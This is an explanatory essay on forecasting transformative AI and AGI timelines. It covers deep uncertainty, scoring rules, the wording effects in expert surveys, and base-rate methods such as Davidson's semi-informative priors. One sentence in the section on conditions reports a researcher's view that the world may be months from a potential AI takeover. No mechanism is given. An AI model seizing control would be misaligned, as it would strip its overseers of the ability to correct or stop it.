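# Forecasting transformative AI under deep uncertainty: combining models, expert judgement and scenarios

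## What makes transformative AI hard to forecast

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Governments, companies and charities already make plans that depend on when it will arrive and what it will do, but nobody has a tested method for predicting either. Forecasts disagree widely, even for the nearby threshold of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or beats people at most cognitive work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, found that central estimates from prediction markets and models of computing power fell in the 2030s, while the latest large survey of AI researchers gave 2047.

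### Two precedents in ten thousand years

The usual definition of transformative AI comes from Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) defines it as AI that brings about a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because this definition leaves so much to judgement, Karnofsky added a more concrete test, which AI can pass in any of three ways. It could do all the work that human scientists would otherwise have to do to develop another technology that then drives such a transition. It could do, at roughly the cost of human labour, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages. Or it could drive the transition itself, for example through an extreme advance in surveillance or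 autonomous weapons.

AI could pass this test and still be poor at many things people do well. The term is useful partly because it is broad enough to include such systems. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) points out that rival terms such as AGI focus most of the concern on human-like or very general systems.

Readers often underestimate what "transformative" means. Open Philanthropy found that most people who encountered its definition misunderstood it, perhaps because talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" usually refers to something much smaller. The organisation charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history, and found that the change after the industrial revolution was far larger than any that came with the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars.

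A threshold that high leaves very few past cases. Karnofsky counted two in about 10,000 years, one of them within the last 300, and concluded only that it would be a mistake to dismiss such a transition as impossible. These cases don't give a reliable frequency, because the result depends on where the count starts. Two events in 10,000 years is one per 5,000 years, or a 0.4% chance in any 20-year period. One event in the last 300 years gives about 6%, a sixteenfold difference due entirely to the starting point. The two cases also don't much resemble transformative AI, since the agricultural revolution mostly came before written records and machines didn't take over the work of invention in either case.

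### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

An insurer cannot say which houses will burn down next year, but it knows roughly how many in every thousand will. The economist Frank Knight based a theory of profit on the distinction between this kind of risk and uncertainty. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), he used "risk" only for cases where people know the spread of outcomes across a group of similar instances, either by calculation, as with dice, or from statistics, as with fires. He used "uncertainty" for situations too nearly unique to be grouped this way. Grouping makes risk manageable, since an insurer with 100,000 policies can ignore the luck of any one of them. Forecasters cannot do the same for the first arrival of transformative AI, because there is no group of similar events to average over.

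Policy analysts later widened the idea to "deep uncertainty", which Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) described in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* as a situation where analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, the right model of the forces at work, the probabilities to use in it, or how to value the possible outcomes. AI forecasters disagree about the model when they argue over whether larger versions of today's systems will be enough or some new idea is needed. They disagree about the probabilities when, as Sarma and colleagues observe, people with similar training and the same data reach very different conclusions about dates. Disagreement over values matters more for policy than for forecasting. A bigger problem for forecasters, which Lempert and colleagues also stressed, is that the long-term future may depend on factors that are hard to imagine today. In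 AI forecasting, then, deep uncertainty means that people do not know, or cannot agree on, the model, the probabilities or the full list of outcomes.

The Channel Tunnel shows on a small scale how forecasts can fail when models omit important factors. Most studies of its future traffic ignored competition from low-cost airlines and price changes by ferry operators. Twenty years after the tunnel opened in 1994, it still carried fewer passengers than they had predicted. A wider margin of error on the growth of cross-Channel travel would have helped little, because the errors came from these omissions.

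Engineers also distinguish between randomness, which they call aleatory uncertainty, and ignorance, which they call epistemic uncertainty. *Aleatory or epistemic?* (Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, 2009) classes uncertainty as epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it with more data or better models, and as aleatory if not. The two usually occur together. *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* gives the example of wind on a building. The gusts are random, but engineers estimate how much they vary from limited records, and the estimates improve as the records lengthen.

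AI forecasts also involve both chance and ignorance. For today's forecaster, whether a war interrupts the supply of chips in 2031 is close to chance. But research could uncover whether today's methods can reach the threshold at all, so a forecaster who gets that wrong does so out of ignorance. The philosopher Toby Ord doubts that waiting until somebody knows more will help. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), an essay for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the AI transition, he expects the uncertainty to last until the events are upon us, when only the bluntest responses remain.

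Analysts have long disagreed over whether probabilities can represent deep uncertainty. According to Experts in Uncertainty's *Deep Uncertainty*, some think subjective probability is enough if the analyst checks how far the answer depends on the assumptions. Others hold, often in Knight's language, that in some contexts nobody can define the probabilities. Walker, Lempert and Kwakkel say that probability cannot capture doubt about a model's structure or cases where experts cannot agree on the numbers, a description that fits AI forecasting rather well. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* adds the practical objection that "predict-then-act" methods, which require a prediction before anyone chooses a policy, make experts overconfident and the public distrustful.

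Still, planners cannot avoid probabilities altogether. Ord gives transformative AI about a 1-in-5 chance of arriving within five years, so he thinks a book that needs about five years to have its effect can be worth writing. Someone who started the same book without giving a probability would be making a similar bet implicitly. Knight himself noticed that people express their opinions as so many successes in so many trials. He thought that whether the uncertainty was measurable made no practical difference to a person facing a single case on its own merits.

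### Putting numbers on belief

A probability of this kind is a degree of belief, because there is no long run of similar cases from which to calculate a frequency. Someone whose degree of belief in an event is 20% should be indifferent between winning a prize if the event happens and winning the same prize if they draw a red ball from an urn of 20 red balls and 80 white ones. Careful forecasters separately state how firmly they hold their probability, since the number alone doesn't show this. For example, in 2016 Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. He was fairly confident that a thorough investigation would support that estimate, and highly confident that it would support a chance of 1% or more.

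Forecasters often restate a probability as odds, the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it does not. A 20% chance becomes 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Odds make it easy to update on new evidence. If an observation is three times as likely when the event is coming as when it is not, the odds triple from 0.25 to 0.75, and the probability rises from 20% to 0.75/1.75, or 43%.

A forecast of when AI will reach a stated threshold spreads 100% probability over the years to come and "never". People in the field call this probability distribution a "timeline". Ord's example is the timeline of Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The mode, or single most likely year, is 2028, but Kokotajlo gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median, the year by which he thinks arrival is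 as likely as not, is 2030. It is later than the mode because the distribution has a long tail of late dates. His 80% interval, which leaves out the earliest 10% and the latest 10% of the probability, runs from 2027 to some year after 2050.

Shortening this timeline to "2028" therefore gives a date by which the forecaster thinks the event will probably not have happened. The median is better, but Ord objects that listeners hear "four years" as "between three and five". His own timeline for transformative AI has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away. An average date would be worse still, because a forecaster who gives even a 5% chance that the event never happens has no average date.

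Calibration and the Brier score are two standard ways to tell good forecasters from bad ones. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance will happen. Calibration alone is easy to achieve, because someone who says 50% every time, on questions where half the answers turn out to be yes, is perfectly calibrated but provides no useful information. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced in 1950, also rewards confident forecasts that prove right. In its common form, it is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, averaged over many questions, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, while someone who says either 90% or 10%, and leans the right way nine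 times in ten, scores 0.09.

The Brier score also gives forecasters no reason to report a probability other than the one they believe. If a person believes an event has probability *q* and reports *p*, their expected score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is lowest, and therefore best, when *p* equals *q*.

Both checks need many resolved questions, but transformative AI lacks the group of similar instances that Knight considered necessary for measuring probability. If someone gave 10% to transformative AI by 2030 and it arrived by then, they would get a very bad score of 0.81 on that question, but no one could tell from that score whether they were a poor forecaster or just unlucky. Sarma and colleagues count the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. They also warn that good calibration on short-term questions does not guarantee accuracy about unprecedented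 events.

### Foxes, hedgehogs and clusters

Because there is so little record, a forecast depends heavily on where the forecaster looks for evidence. The outside view starts from how similar cases turned out, and the inside view works from the particulars of the case. A couple renovating a kitchen can get an inside-view estimate of six weeks by adding up the days the builder needs for each job, or an outside-view estimate of four months by asking their neighbours how long theirs took. The neighbours' estimate includes delays that nobody thought to list, while the builder's accounts for this kitchen being half the size. For transformative AI, the outside view relies on two poor precedents, and the inside view depends on models that nobody can yet check against the event.

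Other sources of evidence also have gaps. Surveys collect the beliefs of people who know the research first-hand, but Sarma and colleagues note that these people have no record of predicting AGI. Although models of computing power make their assumptions explicit, they depend on quantities that nobody knows well. Trends in measured performance are real data, but extending them assumes that no breakthrough or plateau will come. Lempert and colleagues thought stories were unmatched for helping people imagine a future unlike the present, but that any small number of them was bound to be wrong.

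Forecasters combine models, expert judgement and scenarios in the hope that each has different gaps, so that using several will leave less out than relying on one. This works only to the extent that the sources are independent, and they are less independent than they look, because experts read the models and modellers read the surveys of experts.

The best-known evidence for drawing on many sources comes from politics. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from political experts over about two decades. He sorted the experts into hedgehogs, who explain events through one big idea, and foxes, who draw on many ideas and hold each of them loosely. The foxes forecast better. *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), which Karnofsky wrote for the charity evaluator GiveWell, quotes Tetlock's explanation as reported by the election forecaster Nate Silver. On this account, groups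 tend to forecast better than individuals, and a fox works like a group by asking himself many questions and combining the answers. Tetlock's experts mostly dealt with ordinary political and economic questions that would be settled within a few years, so it is only a reasonable guess that foxes would also do better at forecasting an event without precedent.

Karnofsky's post draws a closely related contrast between two ways of making a decision. In sequence thinking, a person builds a single model, makes a best guess at each step and accepts whatever follows. In cluster thinking, the person looks at the decision from several perspectives, notes what each implies, and limits the weight of any very uncertain perspective, however extreme its conclusion.

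His example compares a charity that vaccinates children with one that does research towards space colonisation. The sequence thinker estimates the lives each saves per dollar, then allows for doubt by discounting the vaccine estimate by 50% twice and the space estimate by 95%, 75%, 80% and 95% in turn. This leaves a quarter of the vaccine estimate and one part in 8,000 of the space estimate, so space still wins if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times the other. Guesses about how many people might one day live on other planets easily produce such ratios. The cluster thinker counts the space calculation as one point in that charity's favour, considers it alongside expert opinion and the record of similar charities, and chooses the vaccines.

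Karnofsky (2014) thought cluster thinking led to better decisions, but he still wanted people to build models. Sequence thinking makes assumptions explicit, so others can challenge them. He also observed that sequence thinkers often ask naive questions about an unfamiliar subject and, with study, come to understand it more deeply than cluster thinkers do.

Cluster thinkers often demand stronger evidence for strange conclusions, a bias Karnofsky named "regression to normality". This matters here because transformative AI is strange by definition. A careful cluster thinker in 1750 might have dismissed a forecast of the industrial revolution for the same reason. But the bias doesn't always lead to dismissal. Karnofsky reached his own 10% estimate after looking at surveys and trends, finding little in either, and spending much longer talking with AI researchers.

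### Two families of method

Forecasters combine the partial views in two broad ways. Aggregative methods merge all the evidence into one probability or distribution, such as "25% by 2030, median 2036, 10% never". Scenario-based methods describe several internally consistent futures, often without assigning them probabilities. In one scenario, AI might take over AI research in 2029, while in another, progress might stall for a decade because money and electricity run short. Aggregative methods help a planner decide how much to stake on an early arrival, while scenarios help the planner picture what it would look like. Many people use both, and the methods can overlap. Sarma and colleagues, for example, advise planners to use probability forecasts as raw material for scenarios.

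A forecaster who wanted to use everything would work through roughly these steps, usually with some going back and forth:

1. Fix the question, by stating the threshold and what would count as reaching it.
2. Find a base rate, the frequency of similar events in the past.
3. Model the path from today's AI to the threshold.
4. Ask experts, skilled forecasters and AI systems.
5. Combine the answers into one distribution.
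6. Break an outcome, such as a catastrophe, into the steps that lead to it, and estimate each step.
7. Take special care over small chances of disaster, where an error in the argument can matter more than the number it produced.
8. Write scenarios.
9. Join the scenarios to the probabilities, act on the result, and revise it as evidence comes in.

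## Fixing the question before giving a number

Seemingly minor changes in the wording of the question "When will AI match people?" move the answer by decades. The best evidence is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run four times since 2016. In the latest round, in December 2024, AI researchers gave an even chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. They put the date at 2098 when the question was about every occupation instead of every task.

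### Every task and every occupation

AI Impacts invites every author it can reach from leading AI publication venues to take its survey. It used two conferences in the first two rounds, and five conferences and a journal since 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports response rates of 17% in 2022 and 15% in 2023. AI Impacts published the latest round in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. For that round, 19,874 invitations brought 2,052 replies, a rate of 10%, according to the Hungarian news site Portfolio (*Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek*, 2026). AI Impacts then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580.

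A low response rate matters most if the people who reply think differently from those who don't. Grace explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods that the 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people with strong views on AI risk would have no special reason to take part. The team also pays respondents and tests its questions on people who think aloud as they answer.

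Some bias remains, and the known biases probably make the forecast dates too late. People who took their first degree in Asia were somewhat less likely to reply in 2023, and those who did reply expected machines to master every task 11 years earlier than other respondents did. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented in the latest round, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts draws on. The answers were also more than 18 months old by the time they appeared.

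These are the years by which the combined forecasts reached 50%:

| Round | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

(Some accounts give 2059 for the 2022 round. AI Impacts published that figure first, and later changes to its code and data cleaning moved it by a year.)

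The two questions are nearly the same. The task question defines "high-level machine intelligence" as the point when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The occupation question defines "full automation of labor" as the point when machines could do the same for every occupation. Both exclude work where being human is an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and concern feasibility, not adoption. Since an occupation consists of tasks, machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation, so the forecast date for occupations should be no later than the one for tasks. In every round, however, it has been more than half a century later.

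AI Impacts assigns the questions at random, so differences between respondents cannot explain this gap. Grace and colleagues say they don't know the cause. One possible cause is that only the task question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Another is that, before answering the occupation question, people had to give dates for the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name a job they expected to be among the last automated. If thinking about particular jobs brings real obstacles to mind, the later date may be the better considered one. But the exercise may also just focus people on the hardest cases.

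In the preprint of the same paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) suggest that some respondents may have considered physical work only if the question mentioned occupations, or may have answered about adoption despite the instruction. Sarma and colleagues make the same mistake about adoption when they describe the occupation estimate as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, even though the question explicitly excludes deployment.

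The surveys are better evidence about changes in opinion than about dates. AI Impacts has kept the wording almost identical, so any distortion in the answers is probably similar in each round. The task date was 45 years away in 2016 and 18 years away in 2024, and both dates have moved earlier in each round since 2022. But someone who quotes 2042 as "what AI researchers think" has picked one of two answers, and the other is 2098.

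### Asking for years or for probabilities

Questions about the same threshold can also be worded differently. AI Impacts gives half its respondents fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and asks how many years it will be until the milestone has each probability of having been reached. The other half get fixed numbers of years, usually 10, 20 and 50, and estimate the probability that machines will have reached the milestone by then.

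A survey can give people a probability and ask for the year, or give them a year and ask for the probability. A consistent person's forecast would be the same either way, so someone who expects a 50% chance to be 20 years away should also say 50% when asked about 20 years from now. In 2023, however, people given probabilities put a 50% chance of AI being able to do every task 17 years away, in 2040, while people given years put it 34 years away, in 2057. The published date of 2047 combines the two groups with equal weight. Giving people years has produced later dates in every round that AI Impacts has analysed this way, and AI Impacts doesn't know which version is more accurate.

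Most respondents probably had no timeline in mind before the survey. Only 7.6% said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human machines would arrive. People who work out an answer on the spot may rely on the numbers in the question, and a question that mentions 50 years makes a distant date look reasonable.

The effect is large, but it doesn't fully explain the change between 2022 and 2023. Even the later-leaning group's forecast of 34 years was shorter than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years.

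Grace and colleagues also estimated the date indirectly, by asking people how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they joined it and extending that rate forwards. A person who had seen a third of the distance covered in 10 years would have 20 years to go. The median result was 19 years, close to the 24 years for every task and far from the 93 for every occupation. This gives some support to the earlier date, though it concerns single areas of AI and assumes a constant rate of progress.

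A forecaster can use the same trick alone. Write down a probability for 2030, 2035 and 2050, put the paper away, and a day later write down the years for 10%, 50% and 90%. If the two sets disagree by a decade, that decade is part of the uncertainty, and it would be misleading to publish only one of them. Turning such answers into a smooth curve takes further judgement, as Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*

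### Capability, deployment and transformation

Forecasters also disagree because they have different stages in mind. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages. Capability begins when a system with the stated ability first exists, probably inside the company that built it. Deployment begins when people have built that ability into widely used products and ways of working. Transformation begins when the effects on productivity, jobs, security or international politics become large enough to measure.

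AI researchers usually forecast capability, while economists usually forecast transformation. A researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 can therefore both be right.

The time between the stages is uncertain. In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Software spreads faster. For example, ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. Very capable AI might also shorten the gap by helping with its own deployment.

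Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *My AI Opinions* gives separate forecasts for capability and deployment. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He then estimates how long it will take from that point until AI actually does half of those jobs, with a 25% chance that it takes less than three years and a 50% chance that it takes less than ten. Adding the two medians gives 2044, which is only a rough median for deployment because medians don't add exactly. Asked when AI will take over office work, he could therefore answer "2034" if the question is about capability, or "the mid-2040s" if it is about deployment.

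Which stage to forecast depends on the decision. A government worried about AI-assisted cyberattacks needs to know about capability, because a single misused system could do damage long before most firms use anything like it. A ministry planning retraining schemes can watch deployment instead. Transformative AI, as Karnofsky defined it, mostly concerns the last stage, so anyone using an AGI forecast to predict transformative AI has to add an estimate of the gap between them, as Alexander does.

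These differences are easy to miss when people use the same label for different things. Even "high-level machine intelligence" has two meanings in the literature. In an earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, it meant AI that could carry out most professions at least as well as a typical person. That is much easier than the other meaning, beating people at every task. If the definition includes every task, the date depends on the last one AI masters, so one difficult task can delay it by many years.

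### A definition and its arithmetic

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI experts, skilled forecasters and the public, has asked a more precise question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's eighth wave, run in April and May 2026. A commercially available system counts as AGI if, in every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's economically useful non-physical tasks. It must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

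"Commercially available" rules out systems that exist only in a laboratory. The human standard is fixed at 2025 performance, so it doesn't rise as AI helps people get better at their jobs. The cost limit excludes work that AI can do only at a price nobody would pay. If a week of an accountant's work costs $2,000, a system that does it for $9,000 passes and one that does it for $11,000 fails.

Even so, the threshold changes within the same post. A footnote describes it as beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, with no cost limit. An AI better than 95% of lawyers, but worse than the best, could meet the main definition for law but not the one in the footnote.

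The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panelists would agree that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median year for it was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

To get an ordinary timeline, multiply the conditional chances by 80%:

- by 2039: 0.80 × 0.25 = 20%
- by 2050: 0.80 × 0.50 = 40%
- by 2065: 0.80 × 0.75 = 60%

The overall chance of arrival therefore reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 0.50/0.80, or 62.5%, which is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065. A straight line between them puts this at about 2057, not 2050. The institute's heading gives a median forecast of AGI by 2050 without stating the condition, which makes the experts' median appear about seven years too early.

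Multiplying the medians gives only an approximate answer, because each median may come from a different person. Suppose a panel has three members. The first gives a 95% chance of AGI before 2100 and, if that happens, a 90% chance that it comes by 2050. The second gives 80% and 30%, and the third gives 40% and 50%. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But multiplying each member's own answers gives chances of AGI by 2050 of about 86%, 24% and 20%, with a median of 24%. The reliable method is to multiply each person's answers first and then take the median, which requires the individual responses.

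### When a panel is the judge

LEAP's question is whether most panelists will agree that AGI exists, not whether it will exist, so the panel's later opinion determines the answer. This lets forecasters ask about broad concepts without specifying, decades ahead, every measurement that would settle them.

The usual alternative is a list of concrete tests. The forecasting website Metaculus uses such a list, and in early 2026 its users' median date for AGI was about 2033. Sarma and colleagues point out that Metaculus's criteria set a lower bar than many common definitions, and that this is hard to avoid. Any criterion concrete enough to check is narrower than general intelligence and therefore easier to meet, so forecasts based on such criteria probably lean towards early dates.

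Questions judged by a panel are easy to misreport, and LEAP's first report misreported one. Panelists had predicted what share of the panel would say that the state of AI in 2030 most closely matched a scenario of rapid progress. The average expert's answer was 23%. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) presented this as a 23% probability of rapid progress. After readers objected, including the blogger titotal, the Forecasting Research Institute changed the wording in November 2025 in both the report and its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*. The corrected text says that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario.

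The correction matters because the same expected share of votes is compatible with almost any probability. Three panelists could all expect rapid progress to get 23% of the votes while disagreeing about how likely it is. One might give it a 23% chance and think it would be so obvious that everyone would vote for it. Another might be certain that progress will be moderate, but expect 23% of colleagues to call it rapid anyway. The third could give rapid progress a 40% chance, and expect 55% of the panel to vote for it if it happened and 2% if it did not (0.40 × 55% + 0.60 × 2% = 23%).

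The AGI question in wave 8 avoids this problem by having panelists estimate the chance that more than half the panel will agree. If the progress question took that form, the panelist who is certain of moderate progress would answer 0%, and the one who gives rapid progress a 40% chance would answer 40%. These answers are real probabilities, but they are probabilities of how a panel will vote, and by 2050 the panel will have different members and the meaning of "AGI" may have changed.

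Votes are also a poor test when the threshold is loose. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a poll of 103 researchers by the news outlet Cybernews in October 2026. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not trained for. About 22% said such a system already existed, 24% expected one within two years and 4% thought it impossible. The poll was small, but the respondents were judging the same AI systems at about the same time. If they can't agree on whether AGI already exists, a forecast of its arrival date can't be scored.

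### Conditions

Many published dates assume that something else will or won't happen. AI Impacts' date of 2042 for every task assumes that science continues without major disruption. Suppose a forecaster accepts a 50% chance by 2042 on that assumption, but puts the risk of a major disruption at 25% and the chance by 2042 at 10% if one occurs. The unconditional chance is 0.75 × 50% + 0.25 × 10%, or 40%.

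A deliberate slowdown is the condition people most often leave unstated. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano sees the world as on pace for a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months, and that he is calling for a pause. If companies and governments paused and no takeover followed, that would not show that Christiano was wrong. A forecaster who wants to be scored fairly should give one probability of takeover if there is no pause, and another that a pause happens.

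### A checklist

Before giving a number, a forecaster should be able to fill in five things:

1. The threshold: which tasks or occupations, what share of them, how well AI must do them and compared with whom, and whether physical work counts.
2. The cost: the most that running the system may cost, relative to human labour.
3. The judge: who decides, on what evidence, and what happens if they disagree or no longer exist.
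4. The date: a deadline, and whether it applies to a system's first existence, its commercial release or its wide use.
5. The conditions: whether the forecast assumes no war, no economic collapse and no deliberate slowdown, and how likely those assumptions are to hold.

"When will we get AGI?" might become "What is the chance that, by 31 December 2035, a commercially available AI system will complete at least 90% of a fixed set of 500 office tasks, drawn up in 2026, at least as well as the median professional and at no greater cost?" Reviewers who don't know which work is the AI's would judge the results. The forecast would assume no government-ordered pause of more than six months.

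## Starting from base rates

Once the question is fixed, a forecaster needs a starting probability. Forecasters usually estimate one by counting past cases, but AGI has never arrived. Using its past frequency of zero as the probability would mean that it can never happen. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace found a better way to estimate a probability from an unbroken run of identical results.

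### Laplace's rule of succession

Laplace imagined someone who knows nothing about astronomy but has seen the sun rise on each of *N* days. His rule gives a probability of (*N* + 1)/(*N* + 2) that it will rise tomorrow, which is 80% after three sunrises and close to 100% after a lifetime.

The same reasoning works for a run of failures. Suppose every trial has the same unknown chance *p* of success, and that at the start all values of *p* between 0 and 1 are equally likely. The probability of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so an observer who has seen them should weight each value of *p* by that amount. The chance that the next trial succeeds is the weighted average of *p*, with both integrals running from 0 to 1:

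∫ *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* ÷ ∫ (1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* = 1/(*n* + 2)

The observer would get the same answer by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the real record and then taking the frequency.

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) applied the rule to AGI, defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. AI research is usually dated from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College. If each year since then counts as a trial, there were 64 failures by 2020, which gives a 1/66 chance of AGI in the next year and a 20% chance by 2036.

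Davidson rejected this result because Laplace's rule also implies that AGI had a 50% chance of arriving in the first year of research and a 91% chance within ten years. Ambitious research projects almost never succeed that fast. Worse, the ten-year figure depends on the length of a trial, falling to 83% for two years and rising to 99% for a month.

### Semi-informative priors

Davidson's solution was to choose the chance of success on the first trial instead of accepting Laplace's 50%. Call this chance 1/*m*. The simplest way to build it in is to start as if the observer had already seen *m* − 2 failures. Replacing *n* with *n* + *m* − 2 in Laplace's formula gives the chance of success on the next trial after *n* real failures:

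1/(*m* + *n*)

The chance of at least one success in the next *k* trials follows by multiplying the chances of failure, where nearly everything cancels:

*k*/(*m* + *n* + *k* − 1)

If *m* is 300 and each year since 1956 counts as one trial, there have been 70 failures by 2026, and the chance of AGI in the next year is 1/370. The chance of ten more failures is 369/370 × 370/371 × … × 378/379, or 369/379, so the chance of AGI within ten years is 10/379, about 2.6%.

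The first-trial chance matters a great deal, as these results show:

| First-trial chance | AGI by 2036, seen from 2020 | AGI by 2036, seen from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 20% | 12% |
| 1/50 | 12% | 7.8% |
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.5% | 0.9% |

With *m* = 300, the forecast falls from 4.2% to 2.6% almost entirely because six fewer years are left. The six extra failures only lowered the yearly chance from 1/364 to 1/370. Decades of failed attempts are therefore a weak argument that AGI must be far off. Seventy years of failure should sharply lower the forecasts of people who expected success within a few years, but hardly change those of people who expected it to take centuries. Very low forecasts in this framework come mainly from an initial assumption that AGI is extremely hard.

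To choose *m*, Davidson looked at four groups of comparable cases, or reference classes:

- **Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build.** His 11 successful examples took a median of 75 years. After allowing for the failures missing from such a list, he gave a conservative estimate of 1/300, which means a 25% chance within a century of effort. His optimistic estimate was 1/50.
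- **Technologies that transformed work and society.** Counting two such transformations in history, and allowing for faster technological progress in modern times, he put the chance below 1/130.
- **Famous mathematical conjectures.** An unsolved one had about a 1/170 chance of being solved in any given year.
- **Other transformative technologies that people were trying to build in 2020.** Davidson supposed there were ten of these and expected fewer than 0.5 to arrive in a decade, which suggests a chance below 1/100. This class guards against a prior that predicts too many revolutions at once. A reader of *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* made a similar point, that the same prior should also apply to technologies such as mind reading.

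Davidson considered all four arguments fairly weak. He settled on a range of 1/1,000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central value.

A forecaster can also change how fast failures lower the estimate. The general formula is 1/(*m* + *n*/*v*), where *n* is the number of failures and *v* is the number of imaginary successes. With *m* = 100, fifty failures reduce the yearly chance from 1/100 to 1/150 if *v* is 1, but to 1/600 if *v* is 0.1. Davidson thought the drop to 1/600 was far too large, since fifty failures aren't very surprising when the yearly chance is 1 in 100. He preferred values of *v* between 0.5 and 1.

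The starting date matters much less when years are weighted by technological progress. If every year counted equally, starting in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have been trying to automate their work since then, would cut the estimate from 4.2% to 0.22%. But technology advanced much more slowly in the Bronze Age than it does today. When Davidson weighted years to reflect this, the whole period before 1956 counted as only 139 trials, and the estimate came out at 3.1%.

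### Counting effort instead of years

A calendar year is a crude unit for a trial, because far more people worked on AI in 2020 than in 1960. Davidson therefore tried defining a trial as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI. He used percentages because he didn't know even roughly how much effort AGI would take, and thought each doubling of total effort was about as likely to produce it as the last.

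Davidson set the first-trial chance so that the forecast for a field growing at 4.3% a year, the average for American research since 1930, would stay the same as before. AI research was growing at about 11%, which produces roughly 2.5 times as many trials a year. In the example above, the 70 past years count as about 174 ordinary ones and the next ten as about 25. The chance of AGI within ten years becomes 25/(300 + 174 + 25 − 1), or 5%, nearly double the earlier figure. Davidson's own calculation, made from 2020, gave 8% by 2036.

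He also defined a trial as a 1% increase in the computing power used to train the largest AI system so far. Computing was getting cheaper and companies were spending more on it, so many trials would occur before 2036. He considered spending of between $100 million and $100 billion on the largest training run by then. His central estimate was 15%, partly because he gave half the weight to versions that start counting trials only when computers became powerful enough to rival the brain.

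Davidson combined the three kinds of trial, with a 10% initial weight on AGI being impossible. He then adjusted the weights by how well each version had predicted the failures so far. For example, suppose first-trial chances of 1/100 and 1/1,000 start with equal weight. The chance of no AGI in 64 years is 61% under the first and 94% under the second, so after 64 years without AGI their weights become 39% and 61%.

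His final estimate in 2021 was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a range of 1% to 18%, and a 20% chance by 2100. He also calculated that the 8% would fall to 4.6% if AGI had not arrived by 2025. The lower figure is the better starting point for someone who accepts his inputs in late 2026.

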